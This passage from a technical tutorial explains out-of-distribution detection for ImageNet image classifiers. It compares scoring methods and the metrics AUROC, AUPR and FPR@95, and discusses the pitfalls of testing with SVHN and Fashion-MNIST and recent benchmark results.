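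This formula assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape, which may not be true of real features. It can also fail numerically, as when Hendrycks and colleagues tried it with 1,000 classes and kept getting invalid results because the matrices were nearly non-invertible. A variant called the relative Mahalanobis distance also fits a single Gaussian to all the training features and uses it as a background for comparison.

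The nearest-neighbour score, or KNN, makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) first scales every feature vector to length 1, which gives $u = h / \lVert h \rVert_2$. It then measures the distance from the test image to every stored training image and sorts the distances. If $u_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training vector, the score is

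$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert u - u_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

With $k = 1$, a single odd training image could make a foreign image look familiar. A larger $k$ requires several training images to be nearby. Because of the scaling, KNN compares only the directions of feature vectors.

The drawback of KNN is that it must store the training features. For ResNet-50, the features of all 1.2 million ImageNet training images take up about 10 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Zhang and colleagues also warn that stored features can make a system vulnerable to attacks on the privacy of its training data.

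### Combining features with logits

A score based only on distances in feature space ignores the weights that the classifier uses to tell classes apart, while a score based only on logits can miss unusual features. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, uses both. Wang and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the constants $b$ drop out of the formula for the logits.
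2. Find the directions in which the training features vary most, and keep the leading ones as the "principal space".
3. Take the part of the test image's features that lies outside this space. Call this residual $r$.
4. Multiply the length of $r$ by a constant $\alpha$ to get a "virtual logit" for an imaginary OOD class. The constant is the average largest logit on a sample of training images divided by their average residual length, which puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones.
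5. Add the virtual logit to the real ones and apply the softmax. The probability of the imaginary class is the image's OOD score.

With the sign reversed, so that higher again means more in-distribution, this ranks images in the same order as

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k} - \alpha \lVert r \rVert_2$$

ViM is therefore the energy score with a penalty for unusual features. The penalty could correct the energy score's incorrect ranking of the dim dog and the new animal. If their virtual logits are 2 and 6, their ViM scores are 4.04 − 2 = 2.04 and 6.69 − 6 = 0.69, so the dog scores higher.

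ReAct and ASH change the features before the final layer computes the logits. Sun, Guo and Li noticed in *ReAct* that OOD images often produce a few extremely large features, which can push up the logits. ReAct replaces every feature above a cap $c$ with $c$, recomputes the logits and usually applies the energy score. Suppose a logit is the sum of four features. An ID image with features 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 gets 3.2, and an OOD image with 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 2.9 gets 3.3. With a cap of 1, the ID image still gets 3.2, but the OOD image gets only 1.4.

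Sun and colleagues set the cap at the 90th percentile of the features of ID images, which they chose by testing on images of random noise. Capping lowered the classifier's accuracy from 75.08% to 73.75%, but using the uncapped features to choose the label avoids this loss. They showed theoretically that capping helps when OOD features have a long upper tail. They observed such a tail on four datasets but did not determine its cause.

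ASH removes most of the features, starting with the smallest, and simplifies the rest. One version, ASH-B, sets all the remaining features to the same value. The final layer then computes the logits from these features.

| Score | Part of the network it uses | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Probabilities | Nothing |
| MaxLogit | Logits | Nothing |
| Energy | Logits | Nothing |
| Mahalanobis | Features | Class averages and covariance of the training features |
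| KNN | Direction of the feature vector | Stored training features |
| ViM | Features and logits | Principal space and scaling constant from training images |
| ReAct | Capped features, then logits | A cap estimated from ID images |
| ASH | Thinned-out features, then logits | The share of features to remove |

Some of these scores need training data, which can rule them out. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* that whoever runs a detector may not have the training images, and that statistics computed from those images can become invalid when conditions change. Zhang and colleagues timed detectors on batches of 200 images and found that MSP, MaxLogit and ReAct added little to the classifier's running time, while KNN and ASH were among those that could add far more. No score was best on every dataset in their tests.

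### AUROC, AUPR and FPR@95

Once every image has a score, the experimenter has to summarise how well the scores separate the two groups. Accuracy is a poor choice. With 50,000 ImageNet images and 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, a detector that never flags anything is right 83% of the time. Researchers instead report three other measures, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose that five ID images and four OOD images have these scores:

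- **ID:** 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.40
- **OOD:** 0.85, 0.60, 0.30, 0.20

**AUROC**, as before, is the chance that a random ID image outscores a random OOD image. Ties count as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{ID}} > S_{\text{OOD}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(S_{\text{ID}} = S_{\text{OOD}})$$

There are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of one ID image and one OOD image. The ID images with scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than all four OOD images. The ID image at 0.80 scores higher than every OOD image except the one at 0.85, and the ID image at 0.40 scores higher than two. The ID image therefore has the higher score in 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 17 pairs, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 85%.

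The full name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, refers to another way of getting the same number. Lowering the threshold gradually from the top accepts more and more images of both kinds:

| Threshold | ID images accepted | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.80 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.40 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.20 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 |

The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted at every possible threshold. The area under it is again 0.85. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing each score with its logarithm, for example, doesn't change it.

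**FPR@95**, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, describes a single threshold. It is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. The example has only five ID images, so reaching 95% means accepting all five. This lowers the threshold to 0.40 and lets in two of the four OOD images, so FPR@95 is 50%. Accepting four ID images would let in only one OOD image, a false positive rate of 25%, but the true positive rate would be 80%.

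**AUPR** is the area under the precision-recall curve. To calculate it, the experimenter must choose one group as the positives. Recall is the share of all positives that the detector identifies, and precision is the share of the images it identifies as positive that are positive. If the ID images are the positives and the images are ranked from highest score to lowest, the ID images are in first, second, third, fifth and seventh place, where the precision is 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 5/7. Averaging these values, a common way to calculate AUPR, gives 90.3%.

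### Which images are the positives?

Papers disagree about which group to call positive. OpenOOD v1.5 gives that name to the OOD images, following a wider convention in which the positives are the anomalies that a detector looks for. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give it to the ID images, and so do Liu and colleagues and the ODIN paper. Changing the convention has these effects on the example:

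| Measure | ID images as positives | OOD images as positives |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 85% | 85% |
| AUPR | 90.3% | 85.4% |
| AUPR expected from random scores | About 56% | About 44% |
| FPR@95 | 50% of OOD images accepted | 40% of ID images flagged |

AUROC stays the same when the OOD images are called positive instead of the ID images, as long as the signs of the scores are also reversed. Hendrycks and Gimpel show this by noting that an ID score $S$ is higher than an OOD score $E$ exactly when $-E$ is higher than $-S$. Reversing only the labels or only the signs turns an AUROC of 85% into 15%. A result far below 50% is therefore a reason to check the code, although detectors sometimes do perform worse than chance.

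FPR@95 means something different when OOD images are the positives. The threshold must then flag 95% of the OOD images, and FPR@95 is the share of ID images flagged by mistake. In the example, catching all four OOD images requires flagging every image that scores 0.85 or lower, including the ID images at 0.80 and 0.40. That is two of the five ID images, so FPR@95 is 40%. The 50% under the other convention is the share of OOD images missed.

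Hendrycks and colleagues give a reason to prefer the false-alarm version. They regard the share of anomalies caught as a safety requirement, and each false alarm may take up a person's time. But setting its threshold requires OOD images, and each OOD dataset produces its own threshold, so SVHN and Fashion-MNIST would be judged at different settings of the same detector. When the ID images are the positives, one threshold serves every test set, and the experimenter can choose it before seeing any OOD image. That is closer to how someone would have to use a detector in practice, so FPR@95 below always means the share of OOD images wrongly accepted.

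Even a single paper can mix the two meanings. Liang and colleagues describe the false positive rate in words as the chance of mistaking an ID image for OOD, but their formula calculates the chance that an OOD image scores above the threshold, which is the opposite mistake. Readers can check the formula or the code to see which mistake a published FPR@95 measures.

AUPR is even harder to compare between papers because it depends on the proportions of the two groups as well as on the choice of positives. Random scores give an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives. In one experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles, then also gave it words from tweets. MSP separated the two groups with an AUROC of 80%. Its AUPR was 98% with the newspaper words as positives and 41% with the tweets as positives. Random scores would have reached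 92% and 7.7% respectively, so the 41% is further above chance than the 98%.

The same problem affects the datasets here. With OOD images as positives and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images as negatives, random scores would give an AUPR of about 34% on SVHN's 26,032 test images and 17% on Fashion-MNIST's 10,000. A detector could then have a higher AUPR on SVHN only because SVHN is larger. Published results for MSP on ImageNet vary even more. Hendrycks and colleagues report an average AUPR of 37.0% and an AUROC of 85.2%, while Sun and colleagues report a much higher AUPR, 95.76%, with a lower AUROC, 81.99%. The two papers use different OOD images, but the AUPR gap is due far more to which images count as positives, and in what proportion, than to any difference in detection.

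### When AUROC and FPR@95 disagree

AUROC combines results from every threshold, including many that nobody would use. FPR@95 depends heavily on the ID images with the lowest scores, because the threshold must be low enough to accept all but 5% of them. A detector can rank most images well and still have a high false positive rate at that threshold.

Suppose two detectors are each tested on 100 ID and 100 OOD images. Detector A scores 90 ID images higher than every OOD image and the other ten lower than every OOD image. Detector B scores 90 OOD images lower than every ID image and the other ten higher than every ID image. Both detectors score the ID image higher in 9,000 of the 10,000 ID-OOD pairs, so both have an AUROC of 90%. To accept 95 ID images, detector A must include five of its ten low-scoring ones, which means accepting all 100 OOD images, so its FPR@95 is 100%. Detector B can accept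 all the ID images while accepting only ten OOD images, so its FPR@95 is 10%. If the OOD images were the positives, FPR@95 would be 10% for detector A and 100% for detector B.

Real detectors are less extreme, but the gap is often large. In the ODIN paper, MSP separated CIFAR-10 from crops of Tiny ImageNet with an AUROC of 95.3%. On Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale, which they call debatable, anything from 90% up is "excellent". But at the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, MSP also accepted 34.7% of the Tiny ImageNet crops. The paper also lists a "detection error" of 19.9%, but this adds no new information because it is the average of the 34.7% and the 5% of ID images that the threshold rejects.

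The choice of measure can even change which detector comes out ahead. Liu and colleagues compared MSP and energy on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with these results for two of their OOD datasets:

| OOD images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy | FPR@95, MSP | FPR@95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 91.89% | 90.96% | 48.49% | 35.59% |
| Textures | 88.50% | 85.22% | 59.28% | 52.79% |

MSP has the better AUROC on both datasets, but energy has the better FPR@95, so a paper that reported only one measure could make either method look better. Liu and colleagues emphasise the fall in FPR@95, which averaged 18 percentage points over their six datasets. The average AUROC rose by only about one point.

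Low-scoring ID images are likely to be common on ImageNet, at least for MSP, because similar classes share the probability. A golden retriever that looks like a Labrador gets a low score even though it belongs to an ImageNet class, and enough such images will lower the 95% threshold. Energy avoids some of this, but Sun and colleagues still found that it had an average FPR@95 of 58.41% and an AUROC of 86.17% on four sets of new-class images.

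FPR@95 is also limited because the 95% acceptance rate is only a convention. An operator who can flag at most 1% of ordinary images needs the false positive rate at a threshold that accepts 99% of them. That rate is at least as high as FPR@95 and could be as high as 100%, so it has to be measured separately.

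## Testing with SVHN and Fashion-MNIST

Converting SVHN and Fashion-MNIST images to an ImageNet classifier's input format leaves traces that a detector can pick up without recognising any house numbers or clothes.

### Preparing the images

For a network that takes 224 × 224 colour images, the steps are:

1. **Copy the grey channel.** Only Fashion-MNIST needs this step. Its single channel has to serve for red, green and blue alike.
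2. **Enlarge the image.** Going straight to 224 pixels enlarges SVHN images sevenfold along each side and Fashion-MNIST images eightfold. The usual ImageNet routine instead enlarges the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224, which trims about two of the original pixels from every edge.
3. **Normalise the values.** Scale the pixels to between 0 and 1, subtract ImageNet's channel averages (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue) and divide by its standard deviations (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225).

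The constants in the last step must be the ones used to train the classifier, so they are the same for every test set. This is easy to get wrong because code written for Fashion-MNIST often uses that dataset's own mean of 0.286 and standard deviation of 0.353. A black background pixel then becomes −0.81 in every channel instead of −2.12, −2.04 and −1.80, so the ImageNet classifier receives the values for dark brown.

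Enlarging makes an image unusually smooth. If neighbouring pixels in an SVHN image have brightness 0 and 140, a sevenfold enlargement with linear interpolation turns the jump between them into seven steps of 20. The enlarged image also lacks fine detail. A row of 32 pixels can hold at most 16 light-dark cycles, and smooth enlargement adds no real ones, whereas a 224-pixel row from a photograph can hold 112. Copying each pixel into a 7 × 7 block avoids the smoothness but creates a grid of hard edges. Padding the image with a black border is worse still, because the border would fill 98% of the frame.

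The missing colour in Fashion-MNIST is an even simpler clue. A detector could just flag every image whose three channels are identical. If 2% of the ImageNet photographs were black and white, this rule would reach an AUROC of 0.99 and an FPR@95 of zero on Fashion-MNIST, although it uses no information about clothes.

Experiments on small images show that a detector can reject most SVHN images without training on class labels. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) trained a network only to tell CIFAR-10 images from photographs in the OpenImages collection. At the usual 95% threshold, it wrongly accepted 6% of SVHN images but 84% of CIFAR-100 images, which come from the same source as CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, a network trained in the same way accepted 14% of SVHN images and 96.5% of CIFAR-10 images. Random scores would have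 accepted 95%. These networks may have learned something about objects, but it didn't help them reject new classes from the same source.

The same paper warns against resizing ID and outlier images with different interpolation methods. A network trained to separate them can then reach 100% accuracy on its training data by detecting the interpolation, but what it learns is useless on other OOD sets.

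Yang and colleagues excluded two test sets, LSUN-R (scenes) and TIN-R (Tiny ImageNet), from OpenOOD for a similar reason: resizing had left artefacts in the images. The ODIN paper had shrunk them to 32 × 32 to match CIFAR-10, and Tack, Mo and colleagues reported in *CSI* (2020) that this introduced artificial noise. The parallel isn't exact, because those images were shrunk by a faulty procedure, while SVHN has to be enlarged even when the resizing is done correctly.

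A control test can show how much the conversion matters. The tester shrinks the ImageNet validation photographs to 32 × 32, enlarges them again exactly as for SVHN, and counts how many the detector flags. The control for Fashion-MNIST shrinks them to 28 × 28 instead and also removes the colour. If the detector flags 95% of the SVHN house numbers and 90% of the photographs shrunk to 32 × 32, the house numbers themselves have added little to the detection rate.

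### Comparing the class lists

SVHN is a new-class set. The nearest ImageNet-1K classes are odometers and street signs, and few people would call a cropped house number either of those.

Fashion-MNIST is not so clean. The table compares its ten official labels with the closest ones in ImageNet-1K.

| Fashion-MNIST label | Closest ImageNet-1K classes | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirt/top | Jersey, T-shirt, tee shirt (one class) | Direct, apart from other tops |
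| Sandal | Sandal | Direct |
| Sneaker | Running shoe | Large |
| Bag | Purse; backpack; mailbag | Large |
| Coat | Trench coat; fur coat; lab coat | Some coats |
| Pullover | Sweatshirt | Some pullovers |
| Shirt | Jersey, T-shirt, tee shirt | Some shirts |
| Trouser | Jean | Jeans only |
| Dress | Gown | Some dresses |
| Ankle boot | Cowboy boot | A few boots |

The number of images this affects depends on how strictly we read the labels. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) uses a strict rule to build NINCO, a collection of new-class photographs. ImageNet classes often have several names, and an image counts as new only if no name of any class fits it. Under this rule, a picture of a T-shirt is not OOD, whatever the picture's size or colour. Pictures of trousers other than jeans are still OOD, as are pictures of many dresses.

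The standard test split has 1,000 images per label, so the two direct matches alone account for about 2,000 of the 10,000 images. If these 2,000 are really known-class images, an ideal detector would treat them like any other ID image and flag the other 8,000. It would accept 95% of the 2,000, so its measured FPR@95 would be 19%. Its AUROC would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. A worse detector that flagged every grey image would get a perfect score.

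Real detectors may well flag the small grey T-shirts, which is correct for shift detection but a false alarm for full-spectrum detection. For a new-class test, the simplest fix is to leave out the T-shirts, sandals, sneakers and bags and report the other six labels separately. Those six labels still include some jeans and trench coats, which only a person looking through the images could remove.

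### Results with ImageNet classifiers

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) used SVHN to test EfficientNetV2-S, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. They scored each image by how much the predictions of 20 slightly different versions of the classifier differed. They created these versions either with dropout, which randomly switches off half of the features before the final layer, or with the Laplace approximation, which draws the final layer's weights from a Gaussian distribution around the trained values.

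Their main measure of disagreement is mutual information. If $p^{(m)}$ is the list of class probabilities from version $m$, $\bar p$ is the average of the $M$ lists, and $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ is the entropy, which is higher when the probability is more spread out, then

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)$$

The measure is zero when all the versions agree, even if they agree on being unsure. They also tried a Brier measure, the average squared difference between each list and $\bar p$, and a zero-one measure, which depends on whether the versions choose different top classes. The AUROC figures, averaged over three runs, were:

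| OOD images | Dropout, MI | Dropout, Brier | Dropout, zero-one | Laplace, MI | Laplace, Brier | Laplace, zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.857 | 0.994 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.876 | 0.753 | 0.721 | 0.935 | 0.892 | 0.894 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.809 | 0.744 | 0.671 | 0.811 | 0.732 | 0.780 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.711 | 0.688 | 0.550 | 0.789 | 0.713 | 0.678 |

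ImageNet-O should be hard, since its photographs were selected because an ImageNet classifier was confident about them. With mutual information, SVHN was the easiest set and ImageNet-O the hardest. The detector scored 0.994 on SVHN but ranked about one pair in five wrongly on ImageNet-O, so the SVHN result alone would overstate how well it works.

The CIFAR-100 row suggests that image size affects the results. Mutual information separated CIFAR-100 from ImageNet-1K better than it separated the full-sized scenes of Places365, even though CIFAR-100 shares several classes with ImageNet-1K, such as tigers and mushrooms, which should make it harder to separate. CIFAR-100's images are 32 × 32 and, like SVHN's, need enlarging. PyTorch's standard settings for this network use 384 × 384 images, so the CIFAR-100 images would need to be enlarged twelvefold in each dimension. The sets also differ in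 content, so only a control test like the one described above could show whether size is a cause.

The Brier measure with dropout scored a surprisingly low 0.580 on SVHN, which is close to chance and below its score on ImageNet-O. One possible reason is that squared differences become tiny when the probability is spread over many classes. Suppose that two versions of the classifier give a dog 90% and 60% for one breed, with the rest on a second breed. For a house number, each version spreads its probability evenly over 50 classes, and the two sets of 50 don't overlap. The versions disagree more about the house number, and mutual information reflects this, with 0.69 against 0.06 for the dog. The Brier measure ranks them the wrong way round, with 0.01 for the house number and 0.045 for the dog.

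Hofman and colleagues conclude that mutual information was the best of the three measures for OOD detection, but they caution that this may depend on the kind of shift. Their table supports this caution. With dropout, the Brier measure does better than the zero-one measure on three of the four datasets but much worse on SVHN.

Figures for Fashion-MNIST with an ImageNet classifier are harder to find. Hofman and colleagues use the dataset only for active learning, in which a small network selects which images to label next. *One Model, Many Behaviors* includes it among its "extreme-OOD" sets. Anyone adding Fashion-MNIST to an ImageNet test will therefore have few published numbers to compare with, and should check how those studies handled T-shirts and sandals, which are also ImageNet classes.

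### Generative models that preferred house numbers

SVHN can be hard to detect, even though it looks very unlike a photograph of a dog. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) showed this for generative models, which learn the density $p(x)$ that density-based detectors rely on. A model called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, gave SVHN images higher densities than CIFAR-10's own images. A model trained on ImageNet also gave SVHN images higher densities than ImageNet's own.

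Researchers usually report density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged about 3.46 bits per dimension and SVHN images about 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference adds up to roughly 3,300 bits, which means a typical SVHN image had a density about $2^{3300}$ times as high as a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced much of this to simple statistics. SVHN and CIFAR-10 images have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's vary less, so its images lie nearer the middle of the distribution. A Gaussian example shows why that matters. Suppose that each of 3,072 pixels follows an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in the training images. The log density of an image is then

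$$\log p(x) = \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert_2^2$$

Training images have an average squared length of 3,072. If the test pixels have the same mean but half the standard deviation, the average squared length falls to 768, and the average log density rises by (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152. The image with the highest density has every pixel at zero, and the training distribution would almost never produce such a featureless picture.

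Serrà and colleagues (2019) linked the anomaly to image complexity. They found that generative models tend to give high densities to images that compress well, and that correcting for compressed size removed much of the problem. House numbers are usually plain digits on a plain background, so they compress well. Enlarging them to 224 × 224 would probably make the anomaly worse, because each pixel becomes easier to predict from its neighbours.

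*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* adds a theoretical reason for distrusting density. Suppose that we train an ideal classifier to separate ID images from uniform random noise, which has the same density everywhere. With suitable units, that noise density is 1, and the classifier's probability that an image is ID is

$$\frac{p(x)}{p(x) + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the ratio of noise images to ID images. This fraction rises whenever $p(x)$ rises, so it ranks images in exactly the same order as the density does. Even a perfect density model is therefore only as good a detector as a classifier that has learned to tell photographs from static, and there is no reason why such a classifier should recognise a house number as foreign.

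None of this applies directly to MSP or the energy score, which don't model the pixels. But the anomaly makes SVHN a useful test for any detector that relies on density, and it shows that a detector may not flag an image that looks strange to a person.

### SVHN as training data

Some methods train a detector on examples of OOD images, called outliers, in the hope that it will also recognise other kinds. Using SVHN as the outlier set is a bad way to do this. If $\pi$ is the share of ID images in the training mixture, the best possible classifier of ID images against outliers estimates

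$$p(\text{ID}|x) = \frac{\pi\, p(x|\text{ID})}{\pi\, p(x|\text{ID}) + (1-\pi)\, p(x|\text{outlier})}$$

When the outliers are SVHN images, this detector is ideal for SVHN and should separate house numbers from ordinary photographs almost perfectly. But it has only learned to recognize house numbers, so it may classify a giraffe as ID with near certainty because a giraffe looks nothing like a house number.

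Bitterwolf and colleagues tried this with CIFAR as the ID set. They report that the outlier classifier's output is not very informative when the test images differ greatly from the outliers it was trained on, and they cite their SVHN experiments as a case where it helps to add the confidence of an ordinary classifier. One of their scores multiplies the two:

$$S(x) = p(\text{ID}|x) \cdot \max_k\, p(k|x, \text{ID})$$

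Suppose the outlier classifier gives both a dog and a giraffe a 99% probability of being ID, while the ordinary classifier's top probability is 90% for the dog and 40% for the giraffe. The combined scores are 0.89 and 0.40, so the dog ranks well above the giraffe. This difference comes entirely from the ordinary classifier, so training on SVHN did not help to separate the two images.

They recommend a large and varied collection of natural images as the outlier set. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on outliers. With OpenImages as the outliers and CIFAR-10 as the ID set, it reduced FPR@95 on SVHN from 48% to 10%, even though the network wasn't trained on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, the reduction was only from 60% to 54%. In *UQGAN*, Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann (2022) point out that any outlier dataset covers only a small part of the real world. They instead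 train a generator to produce artificial images just outside each class.

The same concern applies to post-hoc detectors with adjustable settings. An experimenter who chooses ReAct's cap or the size of ViM's principal space by trying values on SVHN has used SVHN as training data on a small scale. The score on other SVHN images then shows how well the detector handles the kind of image its settings were chosen for. *Don't Collapse Your Features* calibrates its detector on part of SVHN, so the same is true of its SVHN result.

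### Easy images as unit tests

The best argument for easy OOD sets comes from the group that built NINCO, which is meant to be hard. In software, a unit test checks that a small piece of a program does something basic correctly. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf and colleagues test detectors in the same way, using 17 types of artificial image that any good detector should flag. These include plain black, white and grey images, single random colours, coloured stripes, several kinds of noise, blurred noise, and ImageNet photographs with shuffled pixels. Each type has 400 images, with the same sizes and file formats as real ImageNet images.

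A detector fails a unit test if its FPR@95 on that test's type of image is above 10%. The number of failures, which should be zero, is reported beside the main result and left out of any average, because averaging with results for harder sets could hide a 20% error rate on plain coloured images.

Many detectors fail. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 26 trained ImageNet classifiers, and ViM, the Mahalanobis score and its relative version each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of them. These are some of the false positive rates:

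| Network | Score | Black | White | Grey | Horizontal stripes | One random colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, pre-trained | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained | ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained | Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, pre-trained | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.5% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, pre-trained | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.5% |
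| ConvNeXt, pre-trained | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2.8% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60.5% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 100% |

ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and "pre-trained" means it first learned from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. The black and white columns contain only 0% and 100% because all 400 black images are identical by the time they reach the network. A failure there is a failure on a single image, but a damaged or covered camera could produce that image thousands of times.

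An evaluation that uses only difficult photographs can miss these failures. With the pre-trained ConvNeXt, ViM had a lower average false positive rate than MSP on NINCO's photographs (41.5% against 47.2%), yet it accepted every black image.

The likelihood anomaly suggests a possible explanation. The Mahalanobis score models each class as a Gaussian in feature space, which is densest at its centre, although almost no training images lie there. With 1,000 independent features of variance 1, a typical training image has a squared distance of about 1,000 from its class average. If a blank image activates few features and has a squared distance of 300, it will score as more familiar than a real photograph. Cosine scores, which compare only the directions of feature vectors, failed several tests on only 7 of the 26 networks. But the relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for a shared background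 and still fails often, so this can't be the whole explanation.

A single line of code could catch blank images, such as the black frame, before they reach the classifier. But the score would still have the weakness, and an engineer can't write such a rule for every simple image that might turn up. Failures can also be surprising. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, one CIFAR-100 classifier accepted 98% of images of uniform noise, while an ordinary classifier for the same task accepted only 23%.

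SVHN and the six less problematic labels of Fashion-MNIST can also serve as unit tests with the same 10% limit. These tests require FPR@95, because a detector with a high AUROC can still fail them. A detector that accepts a fraction $f$ of the OOD images at the 95% threshold can have an AUROC as high as $1 - 0.05f$. The dropout AUROC of 0.969 on SVHN is therefore compatible with an FPR@95 of up to 62%, and even the Laplace AUROC of 0.994 is compatible with up to 12%.

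## Testing with photographs of new classes

House numbers and blank frames can't show whether a detector would flag the giraffe, a sharp colour photograph with nothing odd about it except its subject. The standard test for that is the ImageNet-1K benchmark in OpenOOD v1.5. Zhang and colleagues set aside 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs for tuning detectors and kept the other 45,000 as ID test images. They compare these with five collections of photographs:

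| Test set | Group | Images in the full collection | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near-OOD | 49,000 | 980 ImageNet-21K classes with meanings close to those of ImageNet-1K |
| NINCO | Near-OOD | 5,879 | 64 classes from several sources, checked by hand |
| iNaturalist | Far-OOD | 10,000 | 110 species of plant |
| Textures | Far-OOD | 5,640 | 47 kinds of pattern, such as stripes |
| OpenImage-O | Far-OOD | 17,632 | Varied web photographs that human labellers judged to be new |

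For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets into near and far by content. They decided that this wouldn't work for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that almost anything is close to one of them, so they ran the detectors and labelled the sets with the lower scores near-OOD. The first version of OpenOOD used SVHN with both CIFAR and ImageNet, but v1.5 uses it only with CIFAR and so has no ImageNet score to compare with a new SVHN result. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same near-OOD sets as v1.5 and the same grouping by difficulty.

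### What has improved since ResNet-50

Zhang and colleagues' main ImageNet results come from a ResNet-50 that classifies 76.18% of ID images correctly. These are some of its average AUROC figures:

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| Energy | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| KNN | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| ViM | 72.08% | 92.68% |
| ReAct | 77.38% | 93.67% |
| ASH | 78.17% | 95.74% |

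Replacing MSP with ASH cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 14.8% to 4.3% on the far-OOD sets, but only from 24.0% to 21.8% on the near-OOD sets. KNN and ViM did better than MSP on far-OOD images but worse on near-OOD ones. The lowest near-OOD share, 17.8%, came from combining ASH with AugMix, which trains the classifier on altered copies of its photographs.

These figures are now out of date. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on the same five sets. It also proposes a small change to the Mahalanobis score, which is to scale every feature vector to length 1 before computing the class averages, the covariance and the distances. Without this step, the length of the vector can dominate the score. With SwinV2-B, a transformer, the unscaled score rated images with short feature vectors as familiar whatever they showed, and scaling reduced FPR@95 on NINCO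 from 58.2% to 31.3%. Blank images also tend to produce short vectors, which helps to explain why the ordinary Mahalanobis score accepts so many of them.

The choice of classifier mattered even more. The table gives FPR@95, averaged over the five sets, for a ResNet-50 and for EVA02-L, a large transformer that learned from ImageNet-21K and other images before its training on ImageNet-1K:

| Score | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
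|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.0% | 27.0% |
| KNN | 67.8% | 25.8% |
| ASH | 80.3% | 91.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 19.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.0% | 17.7% |

Plain MSP on EVA02-L did better than any of the 16 scores on ResNet-50. The 17.7% was the lowest average for any of the 44 classifiers. ASH, which did best in the older table, accepted nine in ten OOD images on EVA02-L. It also did much worse on ResNet-50 here than its earlier AUROC suggested. This ResNet-50 was trained differently from the earlier one and is more accurate (80.9%), so a score that works well on one network may work poorly even on a retrained network with the same architecture.

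For results on each set, the most recent source is Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, who tried 21 post-hoc scores on a range of classifiers. These are the best figures for two of them:

| Test set | FPR@95, ResNet-50 | FPR@95, EVA02-L | AUROC, ResNet-50 | AUROC, EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 73.1% | 33.1% | 78.3% | 92.7% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 16.9% | 86.5% | 96.7% |
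| iNaturalist | 31.4% | 1.2% | 93.8% | 99.8% |
| Textures | 33.7% | 21.2% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| OpenImage-O | 44.9% | 5.8% | 91.9% | 98.8% |

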